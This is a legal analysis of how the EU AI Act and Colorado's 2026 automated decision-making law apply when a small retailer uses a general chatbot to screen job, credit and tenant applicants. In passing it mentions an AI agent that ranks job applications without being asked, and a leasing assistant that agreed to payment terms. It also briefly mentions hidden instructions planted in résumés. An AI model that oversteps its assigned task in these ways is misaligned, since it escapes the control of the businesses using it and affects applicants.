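Applicants may have more to fear from another part of the June draft, on abusive requests for personal data. Its example is someone who asks for data hoping the business will refuse, so that she can demand compensation. A rejected applicant who wants to see her score isn't doing this, but a retailer that doesn't want to show it to her could accuse her of it.

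## The EU AI Act: when a general-purpose system becomes high-risk and who answers for it

Under the GDPR, the retailer's duties depend on how its manager reaches a decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, works more like product-safety law. Its heaviest duties depend on what an AI system is for, and most fall on the provider, who must meet them before selling the system or putting it to use.

Those duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift, or because its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes recruiting people and evaluating their creditworthiness. None of these duties binds anyone yet, because in July 2026 EU legislators postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027.

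A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. A tool sold for ranking résumés is easy to classify. A chatbot's provider sells it for almost any task, and the Act doesn't specify whether such a broad purpose includes hiring.

The fullest answer so far is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission published the draft on 19 May after missing a February deadline. On a help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission invited comments until 23 July. No final version appears to have come out by early December. A final version wouldn't bind the courts, but national regulators would probably follow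 it.

### Jobs and credit

For jobs, the list covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's draft interprets this broadly. Scores, rankings and written judgements all count as evaluation if they appreciably influence the decision, even if they don't settle who gets the job. The draft's examples include a tool that gives recruiters a "top 5" they are free to overrule, and a background check that flags unexplained gaps in employment. The woman with the career gap suspects the retailer's chatbot of doing something close to the second.

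A provider can't avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer, because the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, doesn't apply to a decision when a manager really makes up her own mind.

For credit, the list covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or produce a credit score. The draft defines creditworthiness as someone's ability and willingness to pay what a contract requires. It also sets three limits that could matter to the retailer:

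- A system mainly for detecting fraud, such as forged payslips, is outside the list, even if a lender later uses its output to judge creditworthiness.
- A system that only sets prices is outside the list, even if it relies on a credit score. One that both judges creditworthiness and sets the price is inside.
- Credit for things that aren't essential, such as leisure or travel loans, is outside.

The pricing limit looks unwise, because a system that only sets prices can still treat borrowers unequally, as GPT-4 Turbo did with mortgage rates.

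The draft gives ordinary consumer credit as an example of an essential service, so it probably wouldn't help the retailer to argue that a sofa on credit is more like a holiday loan than a mortgage. The limit to essential services is also open to challenge, because the word "essential" appears in the heading of that part of the list but not in the entry on credit.

### Whether tenant selection is covered

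The Act's list of high-risk uses has no separate entry for choosing private tenants. It does have one for public authorities deciding on essential benefits and services, which the European Commission takes to include social housing. A system that ranks applicants for a council flat is therefore high-risk, but this entry doesn't cover the retailer, which is a private landlord.

The entry on creditworthiness may still cover some of what the retailer does with its 12 flats. Under the draft, a credit score that helps decide who gets a home is high-risk, even if a credit agency produces it and a landlord uses it. A prediction of whether someone will pay the rent also fits the draft's definition of creditworthiness.

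| What the system is for | High-risk under the draft? |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting which applicants will pay the rent | Yes |
| Ranking private tenants by references, pets and moving date | No |
| Picking "the five best" private tenants | Probably, if income or payment history counts |
| Ranking applicants for social housing on a public authority's behalf | Yes, under the entry on public services |

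Adding income to a tenant-ranking system could therefore make it high-risk. But the draft limits the provider's compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose. The provider would have to examine how the system assesses ability to pay but not how it evaluates references, even if the discrimination came from the references. A refused tenant is usually better off relying on the GDPR, which applies whatever trait the manager was assessing.

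### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system on the list can escape the high-risk label if it doesn't materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) gives four ways to qualify:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a completed evaluation.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
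- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

The European Commission illustrates these with examples that roughly follow the office manager's drift.

| What the system is for | Closest example in the draft | Exempt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulling licences and start dates out of résumés | Organising information from CVs in a searchable database | Yes |
| Summarising a résumé | Summarising medical reports for an official who must also review the relevant information | Probably, if the manager reads the résumé too |
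| Writing up a job description from qualifications the manager chose | The same task | Yes |
| Working out which qualifications the job needs | A system that generates the qualifications itself | No |
| Saying which applicant is stronger, or giving scores | Scoring applicants' answers in an online assessment | No |

The fourth row, which matches what some recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* described, is easy to overlook because nobody has applied yet.

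Even a system that fits an exception is high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances or reliability. A system that sorts applicants into "stable" and "unstable" work histories is profiling them because it draws a conclusion about each person, while one that sorts them by type of degree isn't necessarily doing so.

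The exclusion makes sense because the exceptions are for systems that leave the judgement to a person. A manager who opens both piles of applications already knows which applicants the software labelled "unstable" before she reads them, even if she thinks the sorting was only preparation.

These exceptions help a company that builds a narrow tool much more than they help a chatbot's provider, because a chatbot that summarises résumés will also rank them on request. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

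### What a chatbot is for

The European Commission explains in paragraph 12 of the draft how to determine the intended purpose of a general-purpose system. A regulator would look at everything the provider has published or agreed with customers, including the terms, usage policy, advertisements and technical documents. If these present the system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly when they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable".

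An exclusion in the terms isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may be hard to meet, since many providers mention human resources and recruitment when they market general-purpose AI.

The objection to paragraph 12 is that the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, so a provider that never mentions hiring hasn't specified it. The Commission's position is much stronger when the provider does mention hiring, because the definition includes uses specified in sales material. A company that advertises résumé ranking can hardly say that this was never its purpose. An advertisement for an assistant that helps "with any task at work" falls between these two cases.

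The Act also calls predictable uses outside the intended purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Under paragraph 12, screening applicants with a chatbot is part of its purpose if the provider doesn't mention that use, but misuse if the provider has properly excluded it. The two rules are compatible, but they mean that identical software can be high-risk when one company provides it and not when another does.

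If a provider did not exclude high-risk uses, its chatbot would be high-risk for hiring and credit, and probably also for school admissions, asylum applications and the other listed uses it could plausibly serve. The provider would have to show that the chatbot met the Act's requirements for each of them. Few companies would take on that much work when they could write a clear exclusion instead, so paragraph 12 may mainly lead to better-drafted exclusions.

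### When the customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose counts as the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The provision expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

Combined with paragraph 12, this gives four different results for the furniture retailer's warehouse jobs.

| The chatbot's terms and marketing | Is the chatbot high-risk as sold? | Who is the provider for hiring? | What is the retailer? |
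| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent about hiring, advertised for general use | Yes, under the draft | The chatbot company | A deployer |
| Hiring consistently excluded, but the manager screens with it anyway | No | The retailer, if her prompts modify the purpose, and otherwise nobody | A provider as well as a deployer, or neither for the high-risk rules |
| Hiring excluded in the terms but promoted in advertisements | Yes, under the draft | The chatbot company | A deployer |
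| Hiring consistently excluded, but the retailer builds its own screening assistant | No, but the assistant is | The retailer | Both provider and deployer of the assistant |

If the chatbot company's terms don't mention the retailer's use, the company answers for the system's design and testing, and the retailer for how it uses the system. This is close to what legislators intended for purpose-built tools, and it is the best result for the retailer.

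If a provider's contract forbids using its chatbot for hiring but its marketing promotes that use, the chatbot is already high-risk. A retailer that screens applicants with it is still only a deployer, because Article 25(1)(c) applies to systems that weren't already high-risk. But deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions also forbid hiring, the retailer breaches both its contract and the Act by screening applicants, even though the provider's advertisement suggested this use.

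**In-house screening assistant.** Suppose the office manager saves a set of instructions with the retailer's criteria for warehouse work, connects the assistant to the applications folder and calls it Shortlister. Her colleagues add new files and get a ranking. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a very similar tool, which sends CVs and a prepared prompt to a general-purpose system and returns a ranked shortlist. It concludes that the company that built the tool is the provider of a high-risk system. The company doesn't need to have altered the underlying model, because it changed the system's purpose. It also doesn't matter that the retailer never sells Shortlister, since the Act covers systems that a business puts into service for its own use.

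**Consistent exclusion.** If the chatbot company has properly excluded hiring and the manager types her requests into the ordinary chat window, the result depends on whether a prompt can modify a system's purpose. Schnurr finds the answer unclear in a similar case, where human-resources staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates systematically.

### Whether a prompt modifies the purpose

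The argument that prompting can make a deployer a provider starts from Shortlister, which is little more than a saved prompt and a folder. If saving the instructions makes the retailer a provider, it is hard to see why typing the same instructions every Monday wouldn't. Article 25(1)(c) names deployers and general-purpose systems, and deployers usually give a chatbot a new task by telling it what to do. If prompts don't count, nobody has the provider's duties when a business ignores a proper exclusion, although the applicants face the same risk.

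On the other side, the provider's documents define the intended purpose, and a prompt doesn't change them. The Act already treats predictable use outside the intended purpose as misuse. If every such use also modified the purpose, a deployer who misused a chatbot for something on the high-risk list would almost always become its provider.

A provider also has to assess a high-risk system before anyone uses it, but a manager who asks a chatbot which of two applicants is stronger can't complete that assessment in the seconds before it answers.

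Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a project that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. Large technology companies would probably welcome a reading that made their exclusions effective without deterring customers. But the warning is fair, since among those customers, businesses like the retailer would suffer most.

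The most workable test is probably whether the business has adopted the use. A manager who asks the chatbot one question about two applicants would be misusing it. If the manager screens applicants for every vacancy this way, shows a colleague how to do it and relies on the scores to reject people, the retailer has in practice given the chatbot a new purpose. Regulators could look for saved prompts, instructions to staff and repeated use across vacancies.

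A serious weakness of this test is that it gives businesses a reason not to be systematic. A manager who writes down her criteria, tests the prompt and reuses it leaves much better evidence that the retailer adopted a screening system than one who improvises a new request each week, even though improvising is a worse method and harder for applicants to challenge. Any line will be partly arbitrary, because a business can drift into using a chatbot for screening without adopting it at any particular moment.

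Schnurr asks the Commission to address this directly, including cases where a system gradually comes to support high-risk purposes through everyday use by staff. He also raises a harder case involving AI agents. Suppose the retailer tells an agent to clear the company inbox, and the agent finds 180 job applications and ranks them without being asked. Article 25(1)(c) is written on the assumption that someone chose the new purpose, so it gives little guidance on who should answer for the ranking.

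In December 2025 the Commission said it would develop separate guidelines on Article 25 during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). They do not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so businesses have no official answer about prompts.

### What a firm of 60 would have to produce

If the retailer becomes the provider of Shortlister, it must produce the same kinds of documents and carry out the same kinds of tests as a specialist software company. Several of these require information that only the chatbot's provider has.

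| Requirement | What it means for Shortlister | Can the retailer do it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | A record of how the assistant could harm applicants, and what the retailer has done about it | Mostly |
| Data governance | Evidence that the training and test data are suitable, with checks for bias | Test data yes, training data no |
| Technical documentation | An account of how the system works, who built it and how, and how well it performs | Only in part |
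| Logs | Automatic records of each use | Only if the chatbot product can create them |
| Instructions and human oversight | A guide to the assistant's limits, and a practical way for staff to overrule it | Yes |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Test results, and protection against tricks such as hidden instructions in a résumé | Partly |
| Quality management | Written procedures, with named people responsible for them | Yes |
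| Conformity assessment | A check that the system meets the requirements, followed by a signed declaration, a CE mark and registration in an EU database | Yes, if it has everything above |

For systems that judge job applicants or creditworthiness, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside inspector. Afterwards it must keep the documentation for ten years, monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents and fix whatever goes wrong.

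With 60 staff, the retailer is likely to qualify as a small or medium-sized enterprise. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, it may therefore submit its technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up, and scale its quality-management system to its size. The simplified form still has to describe how the system works, but the retailer doesn't know how the model was trained.

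Testing for bias is easier. The retailer can swap the names on invented résumés without collecting anything sensitive, though that misses bias unrelated to names. The amended Act lets a provider process data on ethnic origin or health to look for such bias, but only if that is strictly necessary and invented or anonymised data wouldn't work. The retailer would also have to protect the data closely and delete it once it had corrected the bias.

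The maximum fine for breaching the provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a smaller company the lower figure applies, so a retailer with a turnover of €12 million could face a fine of up to €360,000. That is a large risk to take to avoid reading 180 applications, so the retailer would do better to limit Shortlister to extracting facts, which the draft exempts, or to buy a tool whose supplier has already done the assessment.

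### Help from the original provider

Article 25(2) is supposed to fill the gaps in the retailer's knowledge. When a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but has to cooperate with the new one. Since the amendment in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the help must include, where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough to assess whether the system complies
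- information about known limitations and ways the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. Together with paragraph 12, this exemption leaves very little of the duty to cooperate for general chatbots. A chatbot avoids being high-risk only if its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, and an exclusion that clear will usually also end the duty. If the exclusion isn't clear enough, the chatbot is already high-risk, so the retailer doesn't become its provider under Article 25(1)(c).

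One way around this is for a chatbot company to forbid the use of its ordinary chat window for hiring, but allow customers to build hiring tools if they accept the provider's duties. The company would then have to help those customers. But a company that wants to avoid this work can forbid both uses.

Article 25(4) might still help the retailer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a component, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The amendment added AI models to the list of components. Article 25(4) has no exemption for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, but Schnurr finds it unclear whether they still have to cooperate. Even if they do, the retailer has little bargaining power.

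The chatbot company may also not know that Shortlister exists. According to Schnurr, the Act doesn't seem to require a customer who changes a system's purpose to tell the original provider, and a company with many customers may be unable to monitor every use.

### What the applicant can obtain

A business that uses a high-risk system has duties as a deployer, whoever the provider is. The retailer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to overrule the system. It must also make sure its input data are relevant, watch for problems and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

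The retailer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This may be the most valuable duty for the people it turns down, who would otherwise have little reason to suspect a chatbot was involved.

Before the retailer first uses a system to judge creditworthiness, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. As a private employer, it generally doesn't have to do this before using a system to hire.

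Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them if it is based on the output of a high-risk system and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The retailer would have to explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

| | GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Article 86 of the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
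| Does the decision have to be automated? | Yes, though a score can count as the decision | No, it is enough that a person based it on the system's output |
| Does the system have to be high-risk? | No | Yes |
| What does the business explain? | How it used her data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It is therefore most useful to someone like the woman with the career gap, if the manager read her file, took the chatbot's low score seriously and then made the decision herself. The GDPR's right to an explanation might not cover that decision, but Article 86 would.

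Her rights under Article 86 also depend on the chatbot company's paperwork. If the company never excluded hiring, the chatbot is high-risk under the draft, and the retailer owes her a notice and an explanation. If the company consistently excluded hiring, and a prompt doesn't modify the purpose, the retailer owes her neither under the AI Act, even if her score and the manager's use of it are the same.

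The applicant can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, which can investigate whether a provider classified its system wrongly. The AI Act gives her no right to compensation, so she would have to seek it under discrimination law or the GDPR.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 and moved the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. This amendment is separate from the pending proposal to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR.

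One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. If the retailer started preparing Shortlister's documents now, it would have a published standard to follow only for quality management.

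The Act also partly exempts older systems. According to the European Commission's draft, which still uses the original starting date, the high-risk rules apply to a private company's system that was in use before 2 August 2026 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A retailer that builds Shortlister before the cut-off might hope to avoid the rules, but it doesn't control the underlying model. Chatbot companies replace their models often, and it is unsettled whether a replacement counts as a significant change in design.

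The retailer must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, whatever its chatbot is for. This duty applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, and they must take into account the people on whom they use it. Since July, the Act has made clear that they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. An hour of training on how language models produce scores would be a reasonable start for the office manager.

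## Colorado's 2026 law: the conditional exemption for chatbots

In Colorado, the duties of a retailer that deploys a chatbot depend first on how the retailer uses it, whereas under the EU's AI Act they can depend on how the chatbot company words its advertisements. But Colorado also exempts some chatbots, depending partly on the chatbot company's usage policy.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027 about jobs, homes, lending, education, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers private tenancies, which the EU's list of high-risk uses does not. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the law applies to organisations of any size, so it reaches all three of the furniture retailer's lines of business.

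The law replaced Senate Bill 24-205, a 2024 statute that never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) lists the duties legislators dropped, including reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The 2024 statute would also have given developers 90 days to tell the attorney general about any algorithmic discrimination they discovered, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The new law mostly requires that applicants be given information, and it doesn't require anyone to test a chatbot for bias before using it to hire.

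### The chain of definitions

A rejected applicant has to fit her case into four definitions:

1. **Automated decision-making technology** processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person.
2. **A consequential decision** affects someone's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of the listed fields. Setting terms so bad that they effectively shut a person out also counts.
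3. The output **materially influences** that decision if it is more than a *de minimis* (trifling) factor and affects the outcome.
4. **An adverse outcome** is a refusal, or materially worse terms of that kind.

Technology that meets the first three definitions is "covered", and the deployer must give notice before using it. If the decision also meets the fourth definition, an adverse outcome, the deployer must explain it and the applicant has a right to a review. If the retailer's office manager uses a chatbot to score 180 warehouse applicants and rejects everyone who scores below six without reading their applications, all four definitions are met, unless an exemption applies.

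A manager who asks the chatbot what qualifications a warehouse job needs, before anyone has applied, gives it no personal data. The definitions in Colorado's law therefore don't seem to cover that request, although the European Commission's draft guidelines treat a system for generating qualifications as high-risk.

### How much influence is enough

The legislature let the attorney general clarify "materially influence". In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a *de minimis* factor. Under the first, a factor is *de minimis* only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, it is *de minimis* if it isn't a substantial factor, which may be the case when other information played a significantly larger role. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making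 Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the department chose the second definition in its October draft.

Suppose the retailer gives an interview 70% of the weight and the chatbot's score 30%. The first version covers the decision because 30% isn't trivial. Under the second version, the retailer could argue that the interview mattered much more, even if the score decided between two close candidates.

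The second version fits the statute badly because the department has more or less restored a test that legislators removed. The 2024 law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, and legislators replaced that phrase with a lower threshold.

Both versions presume, in the applicant's favor, that an output materially influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, and the result was consistent with it. The presumption also applies when a chatbot screens what the decision-maker sees. The retailer can rebut it by showing, for instance, that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information and had the knowledge and authority to decide for herself.

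Crenshaw objects that the presumption treats correlation as causation, because it applies even to a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion independently. Agreement doesn't prove influence, but the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the retailer is the one that can find out whether the manager opened the file. People followed biased recommendations closely in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, so it seems reasonable to presume that the score influenced the decision.

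### Tools that only summarise

Two exemptions cover summarising. Under the first, a tool does not count as automated decision-making technology if a person uses it "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for "human review of administrative processing". The "of" is probably a mistake for "or". Read literally, the phrase would limit the exemption to reviews of administrative work, which might not include reading résumés.

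The other is clearer and covers actions in which the technology summarises, organises or presents information for a person to review, provided it produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law proposed in the August notice to define "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion.

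With that definition, drift leaves the exemption quite early.

| What the manager asks the chatbot for | Still exempt as summarising? |
| --- | --- |
| Forklift licences and start dates from the résumés | Yes |
| A factual summary, which she reads with the résumé | Yes |
| A summary that calls an applicant "unreliable" | No, if the remark affects the outcome |
| Which of two applicants is stronger | No, if the answer affects the outcome |
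| Scores out of ten, used to reject people | No |

The third row is awkward because the manager may have asked only for a summary. Chatbots can include opinions that the user didn't request, so she could lose the exemption without changing her request, and she might not notice.

A factual summary that omits an applicant's explanation of a career gap stays exempt because it contains no opinion or score, even if the employer rejects her because of the omission.

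### Whose intention ends the chatbot exemption

The exemption for chatbots covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give them information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. To qualify, the technology must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision. It must also be subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its content in such decisions. A policy that allows this use as long as a human checks the result would probably not meet this requirement.

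Exempt technology isn't automated decision-making technology, so neither the retailer nor the chatbot company would owe the woman with the career gap anything under the law's disclosure and review provisions.

Suppose the policy does prohibit this use, and the office manager uploads the applications anyway. She is "a person", and she plainly intends to use the chatbot in a consequential decision. The liability provisions contain a very similar list of verbs but end it with "by the developer". That phrase is missing here, which suggests that a deployer's intention counts too. If only the developer's intention counted, the retailer would escape its duties because of a policy it was breaking, which is hard to defend.

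The chatbot company or the retailer could reply that, under this reading, the exemption would cover almost nothing. The duties arise only when somebody uses the output to materially influence a decision, and people rarely do that by accident. Courts try to avoid interpretations that leave a provision with no effect.

But some accidents would remain, such as the North Carolina leasing assistant that agreed to payment terms, or an AI agent that ranks job applications without being asked. If a manager later relied on that ranking, she would presumably intend to use it.

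The better reading is that a deployer who intends the forbidden use loses the exemption, while other deployers keep it. Taken literally, "a person" could be anyone, so one employer's misuse of ChatGPT would end the exemption for every business in Colorado. The legislature defined covered technology by how someone uses it, so it makes sense to judge the exemption use by use as well.

### Whether an internal chatbot communicates with consumers

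The retailer's chatbot talks to the office manager, not to the applicants. The law's definition of "consumer" includes employees, so on a literal reading the chatbot communicates with a consumer whenever it answers her.

Legislators probably didn't mean that. The definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", and they most likely include employees so that employees can contest decisions about their own jobs. Giving information and making referrals seems to describe an assistant on a company's website better than a tool that only HR staff can open.

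ChatGPT is a harder case than a purpose-built internal tool, because the exemption applies to "technology" and the same technology also serves millions of ordinary consumers. A chatbot company could argue that its chatbot qualifies no matter who is using it. Shortlister, the screening assistant the retailer might build for itself, would not qualify even if that argument succeeded, because the retailer would have configured it for hiring.

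The department's draft rules mention internal workforce tools only to interpret the separate Chatbot Safety Act. In its August notice, the department asked for comments on material influence, vendors and developers' documents, but not on either of these problems with the chatbot exemption. Employers may therefore have to wait for a court to resolve them.

### What the deployer owes

If no exemption applies, the retailer must tell applicants before it uses the chatbot to make decisions about them. A prominent notice on the application page is enough. A business that began scoring applicants without planning to won't have posted one, so it would probably be in breach from the first batch of scores.

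Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the retailer must send her a plain description of the decision and the chatbot's role in it. It must also explain her rights and tell her how to find out the chatbot's name, version and developer, as well as the types and sources of personal data used. For store credit, the retailer can use the refusal notice that federal law already requires if it adds the information Colorado requires. The retailer must keep records of its compliance for three years.

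The statute requires a description of the chatbot's role but doesn't expressly require the reasons for the refusal. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the principal reasons, stated specifically and accurately. An applicant rejected because of a score would also have to be told the score.

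An applicant can ask for the data used and have factual errors corrected, but can't have opinions, predictions or scores corrected. This would help the applicant whom a chatbot's web search confused with a convicted namesake. Under the August draft, the retailer would have to name its sources. If it got the information from somewhere else and had no supporting documents, his word that it was wrong would be enough. He could then have the decision made again with the correct facts, without proving that the chatbot company was a consumer reporting agency.

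The applicant can also ask for a meaningful human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have authority to change the decision. They must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the chatbot's output. The August draft would require a reviewer other than the original decision-maker where feasible, ban automated help with the review and set a 45-day limit.

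The owner of a 60-person business would need less than seven hours if 40 of the 178 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took ten minutes. If all 178 asked, she would need about 30 hours, perhaps roughly what the office manager saved by not reading the files. The business might still argue that it lacks the resources. The August draft presumes that a review is reasonable when the decision is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing in the department's examples.

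In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer may stop after confirming that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. That check wouldn't suit a general chatbot with no known threshold, because the reviewer would have nothing to compare its answer with and would have to read the application.

### When the retailer lacks the developer's documents

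A developer must give deployers a statement of the technology's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as it knows them, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also give deployers the information they reasonably need for their notices. These duties apply only if someone marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology to materially influence consequential decisions. A company that sells a general chatbot and consistently forbids that use therefore doesn't have to provide any of this to a retailer that uses the chatbot for such decisions anyway.

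The retailer doesn't have to write the documents, even if it builds Shortlister. The law's definition of "developer" excludes anyone who develops and uses a tool internally without making it available to others for such decisions. The retailer therefore stays a deployer in Colorado, whereas in the EU it would become Shortlister's provider. Colorado's approach is far cheaper for a small firm, but nobody has to document the tool's limitations.

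A start-up that sells a recruiting product built on someone else's language model would be a developer. The August draft would require the start-up to collect the model maker's documents where possible and pass them on. Those documents may not exist if the model maker never offered the model for hiring.

Suppose the woman with the career gap gets her notice and asks for everything the law allows.

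| What she wants to know or obtain | Can the retailer provide it? |
| --- | --- |
| That a chatbot scored her, and how the manager used the score | Yes |
| The chatbot's name and version | The name, and the version if anyone recorded it |
| Her score and the facts the chatbot received | Yes, if it kept the chat |
| Whether the gap lowered her score | Only by testing the prompt with and without it |
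| The model's training data and known limitations | Only what the chatbot company has published |
| A fresh look at her application | Yes |

The statute partly excuses the missing documents, since the retailer must supply details about the technology and its data only to the extent that the developer provides the necessary information. The retailer must still describe the chatbot's role. The August draft is stricter and would put a deployer in breach if it can't explain how the technology influenced the decision or can't accurately give the principal reasons. That comes close to banning unexplainable chatbots from these decisions, much as the federal consumer bureau's 2022 circular did for lenders.

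Under the definition of meaningful human review, the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the chatbot's output, and the retailer may be unable to get it. Read strictly, this means the owner could reread every application carefully and still not have carried out a meaningful human review. The attorney general would probably not pursue her for that, because someone who reassesses the résumé from scratch has little need to know why the chatbot rated it poorly.

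### How section 1707 divides the fault

A separate section, 1707, covers discrimination lawsuits. A developer or deployer can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws for a decision that covered technology materially influenced, and the court divides fault between them. If the court awards a rejected applicant $50,000 and finds a recruiting-software company 60% at fault and the employer 40%, the company owes $30,000 and the employer $20,000. If the company goes bankrupt, the applicant can't collect its share from the employer unless existing law makes the two jointly liable.

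The developer is liable under this section only to the extent that the deployer used the technology as the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described the same idea in an earlier version of the bill, which made the deployer liable instead if it used a tool in a way the developer didn't intend.

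The word "instead" could affect how much the woman with the career gap recovers. If the chatbot company had forbidden using the chatbot for hiring, the retailer's lawyer might argue that the bias came mostly from the model, and that the retailer should pay only for its own part. If that argument succeeded, she would lose the rest, because the company isn't liable under section 1707. But the section preserves a deployer's liability for its own acts, including unintended uses, and the retailer chose to use the chatbot for hiring, so a court would more likely make it pay in full.

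The protection for developers may also be narrower than it looks. A later subsection preserves any liability under state law that is "separate and apart" from section 1707, and the legislature didn't explain how that subsection fits with the protection. State law also can't block a federal claim, so Mobley's argument that a supplier acts as the employer's agent would be as strong or weak in Colorado as elsewhere.

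Section 1707 also voids contract terms that shift a party's liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions to the other party. A recruiting-software company therefore can't use its contract to make employers pay for its own fault. But this rule doesn't protect the retailer if the chatbot company never intended or marketed the chatbot for hiring and complied with its own disclosure duties. In that case, the clause that the retailer accepted without reading would probably be enforceable.

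### Enforcement, the rules and xAI's lawsuit

An applicant who never receives her notice can't sue over it, because the law creates no new private right of action and leaves enforcement of these duties to the attorney general. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a business 60 days to fix a violation before taking action if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. JURIST put the penalty under the 2024 law at $20,000 per violation, and the new law uses the same consumer-protection statute. If each of the retailer's 178 missing notices counted as a separate violation, the penalty would be $3.56 million.

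The retailer has little reason to worry about that figure. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for its first year of work on the law, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department's October cover letter, quoted by Crenshaw, says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". A furniture shop that began scoring applicants without planning to is not an obvious target, and it would be hard to find.

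The department held its hearing on the rules on October 26 but does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The legislature's deadline is January 1, 2027. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups asked for more time, while EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. The law's duties should begin on January 1 even if the rules are unfinished, because the bill does not make its start conditional on them, although Davis Polk describes it that way.

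It is unclear whether anyone can enforce the 2026 law's requirements. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment, the commerce clause, due process and equal protection, according to HR Dive. The Justice Department moved to intervene. On April 27, with the state's agreement, the federal court in Colorado barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law or any replacement passed in the same session.

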